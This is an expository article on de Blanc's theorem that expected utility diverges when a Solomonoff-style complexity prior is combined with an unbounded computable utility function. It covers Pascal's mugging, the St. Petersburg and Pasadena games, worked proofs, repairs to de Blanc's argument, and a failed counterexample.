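# Divergence of Expected Utility under Complexity Priors and Unbounded Utility

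## What are complexity priors and unbounded utilities?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The theory doesn't specify what probabilities the agent should start with before it has any evidence, or how large utilities may get. A complexity prior provides the starting probabilities by giving some probability to every hypothesis about the world that a computer program can express, and more to hypotheses that shorter programs can express. A utility function is unbounded if, for any positive number, some outcome has a utility above that number or below its negative.

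Peter de Blanc, of Temple University's mathematics department, proved in 2007 that an agent combining these ideas generally has no well-defined expected utility for anything it might do, though each idea looks reasonable alone.

### Expected utility and how it can fail

The expected utility of an action is a sum. Multiply the utility u of each possible outcome by its probability p, then add the products:

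EU(action) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

If there are finitely many outcomes, the expected utility sum always has a value. For example, a bet that gains 10 units of utility on heads and loses 4 on tails has expected utility ½·10 − ½·4 = 3. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the sum may or may not have a value. Games in which a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads have infinitely many possible outcomes, because the game can end on any toss n, with probability 1/2ⁿ.

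Suppose the player gets n units of utility. The expectation is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …, which converges to 2. It is finite even though the payoffs have no upper limit, because the probabilities halve at every step while the payoffs increase by only one.

Now let the payoff double with each toss: 2, 4, 8, 16. This is the St. Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. Every term of the expected-value sum equals 1, so the sum grows without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that every prize is finite, and three times in four the player wins no more than 4. Early answers relied on the fact that extra money matters less to the rich. If utility grows as the square root of the prize, the expected utility of Gabriel Cramér's version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, is about 1.71, the same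 as the utility of a guaranteed prize of about 2.9. But this answer works for every choice of prizes only if utility is bounded. Otherwise, the prizes can be raised until the utilities themselves double with each toss, and the sum diverges again.

Doubt about whether the game is genuine does not make the expectation finite either. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out in 2012 that any nonzero probability of playing the St. Petersburg game gives an infinite expectation.

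The last game is worse because its sum depends on the order in which the terms are added. The player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n when n is even, so the terms are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Added in that order, they approach about 0.69. Harris Nover and Hájek, who introduced this "Pasadena game" in 2004, imagined the payoffs written on cards that someone drops and picks up in a different order. One rearrangement gives half the original value, and others give any number, or plus or minus infinity. This happens because the winning terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the losing terms, and infinity minus infinity has no value. Even a fixed order does not always give a sum. If the player alternately wins and loses 2ⁿ, the terms are +1, −1, +1, −1, …, and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Putting Expectations in Order*, a reply to Nover and Hájek, presents an "Alternating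 St. Petersburg Game" on which standard decision theory gives no verdict even with restrictions on the order.

A divergent expectation is either infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game, or undefined, because its positive and negative parts are both infinite. Neither can happen when utility is bounded. If every outcome has utility between −M and M, the expectation also lies between −M and M, because the probabilities sum to at most 1.

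### Programs, simplicity and the Solomonoff prior

A program is a finite text that a machine follows step by step. We fix one universal machine, which can run any program. A function is computable if some program calculates its value for every input and always halts. Many programs never halt. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program halts on a given input, and no program can solve it in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program halts when its input is its own text, and then loops forever if it does and halts if it doesn't. When run on its own text, D would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

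A similar argument matters for priors. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that no program can list all the computable functions and nothing else. If f₁, f₂, f₃, … were such a list, the function g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1 would also be computable, but it would differ from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on.

Here, a hypothesis is a complete computable description of how the world responds to the agent's actions, expressed by a program. There are infinitely many hypotheses, but because all programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, a prior can give every hypothesis a positive probability without the total exceeding 1, as in 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. The remaining choice is which hypotheses get more probability.

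The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The string "01" repeated five hundred million times is a billion characters long, but its complexity is tiny because a one-line program prints it. A record of a billion coin tosses would almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one, and fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be output by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Changing the universal machine that runs the programs changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other.

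K is well defined, but no program can compute it. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above, say, ten billion bits. That string would then have a description much shorter than ten billion bits, which contradicts its complexity.

Ray Solomonoff built a prior on this idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter describes the prior probability of a string as the chance that a universal machine's output begins with that string when fair coin flips fill its input tape. The flips produce a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the probability of a string x is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x. The shortest of these programs contribute most. The machine accepts only "prefix-free" programs, meaning that none is the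 beginning of another. Two different programs therefore can't come up in the same run of flips, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.

Applied to hypotheses, the Solomonoff prior gives each hypothesis h a weight of about 2^(−K(h)), so ten extra bits of complexity divide the weight by 1,024. Every computable hypothesis still gets a positive weight, because it has a program of finite length, which makes K(h) finite. Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), argue that this respects both Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence.

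Keeping every hypothesis gives useful guarantees about prediction. Sterkenburg sets out the two main ones for a predictor that mixes countably many hypotheses, each with some positive weight. If one of the hypotheses is true, the predictions converge to the right ones with probability 1. And on any sequence of observations, under a standard scoring rule, the mixture's total penalty for errors exceeds that of any hypothesis h in the mix by at most −log w, where w is the weight of h. With Solomonoff's weights, that excess is at most about K(h) bits. Neither guarantee covers a hypothesis with zero weight, so any fix that throws hypotheses out loses both guarantees for those hypotheses.

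*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that different universal machines yield different Solomonoff priors, and that no scientist or AI system could use an uncomputable prior. These are serious, well-known objections to using Solomonoff's scheme in practice, but they do little to keep de Blanc's theorem from applying to it. The theorem holds for any choice of machine and does not require the agent's prior to be computable.

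### Very large numbers with short names

Complexity penalises long descriptions. It does not penalise large quantities, and the two can come very far apart. Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation is the usual way to make this vivid. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation that has one arrow fewer:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
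- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it

A tower of four threes is already a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The tower in the last line has trillions more threes, and nobody could write its value out, since the digits would vastly outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Yet a short recursion defines the arrows, so a program of a few lines computes 3↑↑↑3, given unlimited time and memory. Going from three arrows to four changes one symbol in that program. Most numbers of comparable size have no such short description.

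A prior of the form 2^(−K) responds to the few lines and ignores the trillions of storeys.

### The mugger

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2007, illustrates this mismatch with a story. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. A Solomonoff-style reasoner gives this claim a very low probability. The probability is lower than the short English description suggests, because a full program for a world with such powers would have to specify a great deal, but it is nowhere near as low as 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky compares it to a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3, so the five dollars are negligible by comparison.

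The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite bliss justifies belief in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to answer because there are many possible gods with opposite demands, and one can argue that their equal infinite stakes cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities on the two sides match exactly. Otherwise the difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every ordinary consideration. One commenter on the post objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, which is enough for the argument to work.

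People dismiss the mugger, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason by some bounded version of Solomonoff's method would accept the result of the calculation, whatever it was. He also didn't trust his own dismissal until he could state the principle behind it. He had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and de Blanc in the summer of 2006, and had no answer that satisfied him.

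The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the story to academic readers in a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The victim is Blaise Pascal, who says that his utility function is unbounded, that he values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, and that he neither avoids risk nor discounts the future. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he makes promises. Pascal can resist these at first because he thinks larger returns are less likely. He gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a tenfold return on his wallet, but a much lower chance to a return of 20,000 livres. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep *any* promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger can now raise the payoff without lowering the probability. The wallet holds the equivalent of one happy day, and he offers 1,000 quadrillion of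 them. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, a surplus of nearly 100, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, Pascal commits himself to a lower bound on the probability that the mugger will keep his promise. In Yudkowsky's version, the complexity prior sets the lower bound, because a hypothesis keeps its prior of 2^(−K) however large the stakes. This makes the problem harder to avoid by being careful about what one concedes to a stranger. The problem also arises without a stranger, because a complexity prior includes every hypothesis of this kind from the start.

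### De Blanc's result

Seen this way, the mugging is one term in an infinite sum, and the question is whether the sum has a value. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) studies this question in a simple setting where the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, has a utility for each possible output, and is considering an untried input. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that acts and observes forever and must choose a policy, a rule that fixes its action after every possible history. This setting covers designs such as AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward under a Solomonoff-style prior.

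If an agent's prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, with a computable lower bound on those probabilities, and its utility function is computable and unbounded, then the expected utility of any untried action, or of any policy, is a sum that does not converge. For policies, the expectation is infinite or undefined when utility is unbounded in one direction, and undefined when it is unbounded in both.

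The divergence result combines a prior over all computable hypotheses, computability, and unbounded utility. The computability requirement applies to the utility function and to a floor under the prior's weights. The floor condition is easy to meet, even for a prior that is not itself computable. Suppose an agent gives program number i a weight of 2^(−i), discards the programs that fail to halt, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. No program can identify all the programs that fail to halt, so the resulting prior is not computable. But rescaling only raises the remaining weights, so 2^(−i) is still a computable floor. The Solomonoff prior also meets the condition, since a hypothesis with a program of ℓ bits always has a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ).

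The proof needs all three assumptions, and responses to the theorem differ mainly in which one they drop or alter. Some change the prior, either by leaving out hypotheses or by lowering a hypothesis's probability as its payoff grows. One example is the leverage penalty, which assigns a low probability to one person's choice deciding the fate of vast numbers of others. Other responses put a bound on utility. De Blanc mentions that an uncomputable utility function would also avoid the result, though few people would otherwise want one. A smaller group accepts all three assumptions and the divergence, and gives up expected utility as the rule for choosing.

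## Why does a simple hypothesis with a huge payoff outweigh its improbability?

De Blanc's theorem covers a wide class of priors, so its proof is elaborate. For the Solomonoff prior alone, a much shorter proof uses a search program and a bound on how many bits it takes to write down a number.

Unbounded utility alone does not make expected utility diverge. A coin game that pays n units of utility when the first head comes on toss n has an expected utility of 2 for an agent who is certain that the coin is fair. To earn 1,024 units, the player needs 1,023 tails and then a head, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^308, so that outcome adds roughly 10^(−305) to the expectation.

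Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the agent is no longer certain that the coin is fair and instead holds a Solomonoff prior over all possible sequences of tosses. (If the coin never lands heads, the payoff is zero.) A short program can print n − 1 tails and then a head, and only n varies in it, so the probability that the first head comes on toss n is at least about 2^(−K(n)). *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide to the field, gives an upper bound on K(n) of log n + 2 log log n plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2. For n equal to one million, the bound is about 29 bits plus the constant, so the probability is at least about 2^(−29) up to a constant factor, compared with 2^(−1,000,000) for a fair coin.

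With this ceiling, toss n contributes at least 1/(C·(log n)²) to the expectation, for some constant C. These contributions shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. The 2^j tosses numbered 2^j to 2^(j+1) − 1 together contribute at least 2^j/(C·(j+1)²), which grows without limit as j increases. So the game that was worth 2 now has an infinite expectation (derived here).

A distribution is thin-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls off very fast, and heavy-tailed if it falls off slowly. The fair-coin prior has a thin tail, while the Solomonoff prior has a tail about as heavy as possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how this affects prediction. Given a computable sequence, such as an endless run of tails, a Solomonoff predictor becomes ever more confident of the next symbol, but it approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

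How thin a prior's tail must be for expected utility to converge depends on the utility function. Under the fair-coin prior, a payoff of n has a finite expectation, but a payoff of 2ⁿ gives the St. Petersburg game, whose expectation is infinite. Similarly, under any computable prior that gives each outcome a positive probability, some unbounded computable utility functions have a finite expectation and others don't (derived here). Under the Solomonoff prior, no unbounded computable utility function has a finite expectation.

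### The short proof

The possible outcomes of an action are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, and U(n) is the utility of outcome n. U can be any computable function without an upper limit. In this simple setting, a hypothesis is a program that outputs the number of the outcome it predicts.

For each whole number k, let n_k be the first outcome with a utility of at least 2^k. Some outcome always qualifies, because U has no upper limit. A program can find it by brute force. It calculates U(1), U(2), U(3) and so on, stops at the first value that reaches 2^k, and prints the number of that outcome. Only k changes from one such program to the next. The search routine and the code for U stay the same, so

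K(n_k) ≤ K(k) + c

where c is the length of the fixed part.

Writing down k is cheap. One crude method is to write k in binary, double every digit, and add 01 to mark the end. The number 70 is 1000110 in binary, so this takes 16 bits. In general it takes about 2 log k bits plus a constant. Two to the power of minus 2 log k is 1/k², so the Solomonoff prior gives outcome n_k a weight of at least

2^(−K(n_k)) ≥ 1/(C·k²)

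where the constant C absorbs all the fixed lengths. The utility of n_k is at least 2^k. Multiplying the two gives the least that this outcome can contribute to the expected utility:

contribution of n_k ≥ 2^k/(C·k²)

Each step from k to k + 1 doubles the numerator of this fraction and multiplies the denominator by ((k+1)/k)², which is less than 2 from k = 3 onwards and approaches 1. So the bound grows without limit.

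If U jumps, a single outcome may be n_k for several values of k. But every outcome has a finite utility, so it can be n_k for only finitely many k. The n_k therefore include infinitely many different outcomes, and their contributions are unbounded, so the positive part of the expected utility is infinite.

A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a LessWrong post about the contradictions that unbounded preferences lead to, had already sketched the idea behind this proof. The idea is to choose a utility level at random, then loop over outcomes until one reaches it. No source gives the steps and bounds in exactly this form, so they count as derived here, as do the numbers that follow.

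The proof weights an outcome by 2^(−K), whereas Solomonoff's definition sums over every program that outputs it. The two agree up to a constant factor by the Coding Theorem, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states and proves. The divergence proof needs only the lower bound, which holds because the shortest program is one of the programs in the sum, so the total is at least 2^(−K).

### The bound in numbers

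Suppose C is 2^50, or about 10^15, so that the fixed part of the program costs 50 bits.

| k | Utility of n_k, at least | Weight of n_k, at least | Contribution, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.9 × 10^(−18) | 9 × 10^(−15) |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^(−19) | 0.0004 |
| 61 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^(−19) | 0.55 |
| 62 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^(−19) | 1.07 |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^(−19) | 214 |
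| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8.9 × 10^(−20) | 1.1 × 10^11 |

Between k = 10 and k = 100, the guaranteed weight falls by a factor of 100, while the guaranteed utility rises by a factor of about 10^27. Almost all of the reduction in probability comes from the fixed 50 bits, which reduce the weight of every outcome on the list by the same factor.

Fifty bits is unrealistically low for a program that contains somebody's whole utility function, but a larger constant only moves the crossing point. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits, the bound first exceeds 1 at k = 1,020. If it takes a billion bits, this happens at k = 1,000,000,060. The crossing point comes later by about the number of extra bits, plus a few more steps to make up for the k² in the denominator. Whether an infinite sum converges doesn't depend on any finite number of its early terms, so the value of C doesn't matter. Changing the universal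 machine doesn't help, for the same reason.

A large C does not make an agent safe in practice, even though all the troublesome outcomes are then absurd. An expected-utility calculation still counts each one at its weight times its utility, and from some k onwards that product exceeds everything at stake in ordinary life.

### Slowly growing utility

A natural response is to let utility grow more slowly, as Cramér did with his square root. The function U(n) = log log n grows much more slowly than the square root. It first reaches 8 at n = 2^256, a number with 78 digits, then 16 at a number with 19,729 digits, and 32 at a number with about 1.3 billion digits.

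Under the fair-coin prior, U(n) = log log n is even safer than U(n) = n, but under the Solomonoff prior its expected utility still diverges. The outcome n_k at which log log n reaches 2^k is 2^(2^(2^k)), which is fully specified by k. The slower growth of U makes n_k much larger than before but no harder to describe, so the bound K(n_k) ≤ K(k) + c still holds, and the contribution is still at least 2^k/(C·k²) for some C.

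The search program takes much longer to run, but this doesn't lower its prior probability. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging*, Solomonoff induction weights a program by its length and ignores the time and memory it uses. A program that needs more steps than there are atoms in the universe has the same weight as a program of equal length that finishes immediately.

The argument requires only that U is computable and eventually passes every 2^k, so it works for any such U, however slowly U grows. De Blanc's general result is that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The argument does not apply to a function that grows too slowly for any program to track, because the search for n_k is then impossible.

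The choice of 2^k as the target is also arbitrary. A search for outcomes with a utility of at least 2^(2^k) would work just as well and would add only a few bits to the fixed part. The Solomonoff prior gives simple hypotheses so much weight that doubling the target each time k increases by one is enough. De Blanc sets his targets with a version of the busy beaver function, which outgrows every computable function, so his proof also covers priors that penalize complexity much more heavily.

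### Infinite or undefined

So far the proof concerns only good outcomes. What the total comes to depends on how bad the outcomes can get.

Suppose utility is unbounded above but never falls below −M. The negative terms then sum to at least −M, while the positive terms sum to infinity, so the expected utility is plus infinity. If utility is bounded above but not below, the same argument gives minus infinity.

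If utility is unbounded in both directions, a second search program can look for the first outcome with a utility of −2^k or lower. As before, it needs only k and a fixed routine. The negative terms therefore diverge too, to minus infinity, and the expectation is undefined. De Blanc's 2009 theorem for policies has no condition on the bad outcomes, so when utility is unbounded above, it doesn't determine whether the expectation is infinite or undefined.

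This case is worse than the Pasadena game, where the terms shrink towards zero but adding them in different orders gives different sums. Here the terms grow, and a series can have a finite sum only if its terms shrink to zero, so no order of adding them gives a finite sum (derived here).

As with the mugger, vast goods and vast harms would cancel only if their probabilities matched exactly. In the table, the good outcome at k = 100 contributes at least 1.1 × 10^11 units of expected utility. If a bad outcome had exactly the opposite utility and a weight one part in a million smaller, more than 100,000 units would remain, and the remainder would grow with k. Two programs that differ in even one line will rarely have exactly the same weight, and the definition of the Solomonoff prior gives no reason to expect a match.

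### A gamble under every action

A person can refuse to play the St. Petersburg game, or point out that no casino could pay the larger prizes. An agent with a Solomonoff prior can do neither, because its own beliefs already contain the game.

This follows from universality. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the distribution 2^(−K) gives each object at least as much probability, up to a constant factor, as any distribution in a very broad family, which includes every distribution with computable parameters that anyone has considered. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states the same fact for all computable probability measures on the whole numbers. The constant factor is roughly 2^(−K(P)), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for the distribution P.

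We can apply this to a distribution P that gives probability 1/2 to n_1, 1/4 to n_2, 1/8 to n_3, and so on. Each outcome contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, so P is a St. Petersburg game with prizes measured directly in utility. P is computable, and if a program for it takes 1,000 bits, the agent's prior gives this game a weight of around 1 in 10^301. The game's expected utility is still infinite after multiplying by that weight (derived here). Hájek and Smithson made the same point about doubtful gambles, but here the gamble is already in the agent's prior, so no one has to offer it.

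The Solomonoff prior also contains a game like P for each unbounded computable utility function, with prizes scaled to that function. If an agent switches from U to the square root of U, the expected utility of P no longer diverges, but the expected utility of another game already in the prior does.

The agent faces the game whatever it does, because a hypothesis under which outcome n_k follows regardless of the action is only a few bits longer. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a program that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far, and so fits the evidence, then simulates one long, happy human life m↑↑↑m times. The program's length is a huge constant plus about log m bits to specify m (nearer 2 log m with the crude prefix-free code above). At m = 3 it already contains 3↑↑↑3 lives. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives,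 the sum over m diverges for every decision.

This example assumes that the program has a scratch area where it can calculate m↑↑↑m without that calculation counting as part of the world. The piece acknowledges that this may be strange metaphysics, but argues that the assumption is probably unnecessary because calculating a large number should hardly change how good a world is. That seems right for arithmetic. It is less certain for a program that finds good worlds by simulating candidates, since, as the piece notes, the simulations might themselves contain suffering.

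So when the agent compares paying Pascal's mugger with refusing or going to bed, the expected utilities are all infinite if its utility function is bounded below, and undefined if it isn't. Adding a certain unit of utility to an option with infinite expected utility doesn't change its expectation. A footnote to *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* extends the worry to realistic agents who think unbounded utilities are possible, since they too should give some probability to facing a St. Petersburg case.

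Commenters on that post raised two objections that bear on this proof. The first was that divergence comes from the combination of utilities and probabilities, so unbounded utility is fine as long as extreme events are sufficiently unlikely. The fair-coin game supports this, but the Solomonoff prior never makes extreme events unlikely enough when the utility function is unbounded and computable. The second was that there may be only finitely many possible outcomes, since a limited region of space and time can probably hold only a limited amount of information. An agent certain of this would have a finite sum. But a Solomonoff prior doesn't allow such certainty, because it also gives positive weight to programs that describe larger worlds. That weight is enough for the proof, however convincing the physics is.

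## Would a steeper penalty on complexity help?

The sum diverges under the Solomonoff prior because the guaranteed weight of outcome n_k falls only as 1/k², while the utility doubles from each outcome to the next. De Blanc's 2007 theorem shows that no steeper penalty on complexity makes the sum converge if a program can calculate the penalty. This rules out squaring the weights, for example, or dividing them by a tower of exponents.

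### The assumptions

De Blanc treats the environment as an unknown function h from whole numbers to whole numbers, which takes the agent's action as input and outputs what the agent then observes. The agent knows h only on the finite set I of inputs it has tried. Suppose it has tried 0 and 1 and observed 3 and 5. The rule "double the input and add 3" fits these observations. So does the same rule with the output switched to 0 from input 17 onwards, and so does "3, then 5, then 10^100 forever".

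Number all programs 1, 2, 3, … in order of length, and write φₙ for the function that program n computes. Some programs run forever on some inputs, so φₙ may have gaps. The agent must give positive probability to every φₙ that has no gaps and agrees with the data. It may also consider other functions, even uncomputable ones, but it can't leave out any of these. The theorem adds two premises, one about the prior P and one about the utility function U:

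- **The floor.** Some computable function r assigns a rational number r(n) to every program number n. Whenever φₙ has no gaps and fits the data, 0 < r(n) ≤ P(φₙ).
- **Growth.** Some computable function V is unbounded, and |V(y)| ≤ |U(y)| for every output y.

The growth premise also covers some uncomputable utility functions. Let U(y) be y + 1 if program y halts on input 0, and y if it doesn't. No program can compute U, because such a program would solve the halting problem. The premise still holds because V(y) = y is computable, unbounded and never greater than U(y). An uncomputable utility function falls outside the theorem only if no unbounded computable function is a lower bound on its absolute value.

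By the theorem, the sum of P(f)·U(f(a)) over all hypotheses f does not converge for any untested input a. The theorem does not cover tested inputs, because the agent already knows their outputs.

### A function that outgrows every program

Utility targets of 2^k grow too slowly to offset an arbitrary penalty. De Blanc takes his targets from a function related to the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. For a fixed untested input a, B(x) is the largest output that any of the programs 1 to x produces on a, ignoring those that never halt on it. If none halts, B(x) is 0.

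B is well defined, but no program can compute it. Someone could start all x programs and record the largest output so far, but would never know whether a program still running would later print something larger.

De Blanc's lemma is that B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. Suppose B exceeded f only finitely often. Then B would exceed f by at most some constant c, so F(x) = f(x) + c + 1 would be greater than B(x) for every x. F is computable because a program can contain the constant c even if nobody knows its value.

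Take a program, number s, that ignores its input and prints F(s). It halts on input a and is one of programs 1 to s, so B(s) is at least F(s). But F(s) is greater than B(s), which is a contradiction.

It may seem suspicious that a program can use its own number, since the number depends on the whole text of the program. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that such programs exist, and the construction is short:

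1. Let T(i) be the number of a program that ignores its input and prints F(i).
2. Let d(x) be the number of a program that runs program x on the number x, treats the result as a program number, and then runs the program with that number. Writing the text of program d(x) doesn't require running anything, so d is computable.
3. The function that takes x to T(d(x)) is then computable as well. Let v be the number of a program that computes it.
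4. Program d(v) runs program v on v and gets T(d(v)). It then runs program T(d(v)), which prints F(d(v)).

So program d(v) prints F of its own number, and s = d(v).

### From fast growth to divergence

A program with a huge output is not yet a hypothesis that fits the data and has a huge payoff. De Blanc converts one into the other with a map G on program numbers. Program G(n) does the following on an input x:

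- If x is in the tested set I, it looks up the observed output in a finite table and returns it.
- Otherwise, it runs program n on input a and waits for an output v. It then calculates V(0), V(1), V(2) and so on, and returns the first y for which |V(y)| is at least v.

In the example with data 3 and 5, suppose that V(y) = y and that program n prints 10^100 whatever its input. Program G(n) then returns 3 on input 0, 5 on input 1, and 10^100 on every other input. A slower-growing V would only make G(n) return a larger number.

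If program n halts on a, the search also ends, because V is unbounded. Then φ_G(n) is defined on every input and fits the data, and its payoff at a is at least φₙ(a) in absolute value. G is computable because it only inserts the text of program n into a fixed template.

The remaining step compares payoffs with probabilities. Let q(x) be the largest of the numbers 1/r(G(y)) for y up to x, rounded up. Both r and G are computable, so q is computable, and it never decreases. By the lemma, B(j) > q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, let u be one of the programs 1 to j that prints B(j) on input a, and let f be the function that program G(u) computes. Then

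|U(f(a))| ≥ B(j) > q(j) ≥ q(u) ≥ 1/r(G(u)) ≥ 1/P(f)

Multiplying the two ends by P(f) gives |P(f)·U(f(a))| > 1. The expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms with absolute value greater than 1, so it cannot converge, whatever the order of its terms. Giving probability to extra hypotheses, computable or not, only adds more terms.

The lemma is also why the proof works for so many priors. The prior enters only through q, and B overtakes any computable q.

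### Two gaps in the proof

The argument as de Blanc wrote it has two small holes, and both can be filled (the repairs are derived here).

The definition of q divides by r(G(y)) for every y up to x, including programs y that never halt on a. For those programs, G(y) is not a hypothesis, so the floor premise does not apply and r(G(y)) may be zero. In that case q is undefined, but the lemma applies only to functions defined everywhere. De Blanc's 2009 paper on agents that act over time explicitly assumes nothing about the floor on such programs, but makes the same division. Letting q skip every y for which r(G(y)) is zero or negative fixes the problem. A program can check this because r returns exact rational numbers. The proof still works because every program u it uses halts on a, so G(u) is a hypothesis with a positive floor and q never skips it.

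The other gap in the argument is that infinitely many values of j might not give infinitely many terms, because the sum runs over hypotheses and the same hypothesis could appear for many values of j. But each hypothesis has only one finite payoff at a, and the payoff for j is at least B(j), which grows without bound as j increases. So no hypothesis can appear for infinitely many values of j, which means the sum includes infinitely many different hypotheses.

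The paper's abstract also slightly overstates its result by calling the expected utility of any input "undefined", when the theorem shows only that the sum doesn't converge. With U(y) = y, no utility is negative, so the expectation is plus infinity. If U is computable and unbounded in both directions, the expectation is undefined, because G can search separately for large gains and large losses, as with the Solomonoff prior (derived here).

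### An Ackermann penalty

The Ackermann function shows how little a steeper penalty helps. One version, in Knuth's arrow notation, defines A(n) as n ↑ⁿ n, with n arrows between the two n's. So A(1) = 1↑1 = 1, A(2) = 2↑↑2 = 4, and A(3) = 3↑↑↑3.

One steeper prior gives program n a weight of 1/(2·A(n)). These weights add up to about 0.625, so we can discard the programs that aren't hypotheses and scale up the rest to total 1. The penalty is very steep. Program number one million is short, since a million has only 20 binary digits, but its weight is too small to express in any ordinary notation.

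Such a prior does deal with Yudkowsky's original version of the mugger's threat. Some ordinary program that fits the evidence comes earlier in the list than any program for a world with magic powers and 3↑↑↑↑3 victims. The mugger's program therefore has a probability far below 1/3↑↑↑↑3, and its term in the sum is negligible.

The whole sum still diverges, because A is computable. A direct proof uses the recursion theorem instead of the busy beaver function (derived here). For any positive integer m, some program, number s, computes G(s) and A(G(s)) and then prints 2m·A(G(s)). It always halts, so G(s) is a hypothesis that fits the data. The weight of G(s) is at least 1/(2·A(G(s))) and its payoff is at least 2m·A(G(s)) in size, so its term in the sum is at least m in size. Since m can be as large as we like, the terms are unbounded.

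The same trick works for any floor r that a program can calculate. Program s prints m/r(G(s)), rounded up, so the payoff is at least m times the reciprocal of the probability. A steeper penalty makes s print a larger number, and the text of s changes only where it describes the penalty.

The Ackermann penalty works if it applies to outcomes. If an agent gives outcome y a weight of 1/(2·A(y)) and U(y) = y, the sum is about 0.75 before rescaling. An outcome's utility can be computed from its number, so a steep enough penalty on that number also limits the utility's contribution to the sum. From a program's number, one can tell how long its text is but almost nothing about the size of its output.

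### Goetz's counterexample

The theorem is easy to misread on this point. Phil Goetz, a LessWrong contributor, found the proof too difficult to follow all the way through and tried to build a case in which the premises hold and the sum converges. His post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, lists possible worlds f₁, f₂, f₃, … and gives world i a probability of 3/4^i. These probabilities add up to 1. In world i, action k returns (2(1 − 1/2^k))^i, which is never more than 2^i, and the utility of an output is the output itself. Each term of the expected utility is then at most 3·2^i/4^i = 3/2^i, so the expected utility of every action is at most 3. (Most of these outputs aren't whole numbers, as the theorem requires, but rounding them down fixes that.)

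The arithmetic is correct, the utility function is unbounded, and every listed world has a positive probability. The mistake is in the list, because the hypotheses in the theorem can't be chosen freely. The agent's observations determine which functions it must consider, including every total computable function (one defined for every input) that agrees with them.

Goetz resisted this. He argued that a counterexample can be any case its author likes, and since he hadn't said which inputs the agent had tried, his critics would have to show that no set of observations could lead to his list. One commenter showed this by pointing out that, for any finite set of inputs the agent has tried, some function agrees with Goetz's f₄ on all of them but differs on the rest, for example by returning k for input k. The agent's observations can't distinguish this function from f₄, so if f₄ is a hypothesis,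 this function must be one too. But it isn't on Goetz's list, because each listed world has an upper limit on its outputs and this function has none. Goetz conceded that the commenter was probably right, and later added a warning to the post that the counterexample fails.

In *All of AlephNeil's Comments + Replies*, AlephNeil, another participant in the thread, described the set exactly. It consists of the functions that return h(x) on tested inputs and f(x) on all others, where f can be any total computable function. Finite data therefore do not restrict a function's values on untested inputs. AlephNeil thinks the tested set is not essential to the proof and serves mainly to reassure readers that the result applies to AIXI.

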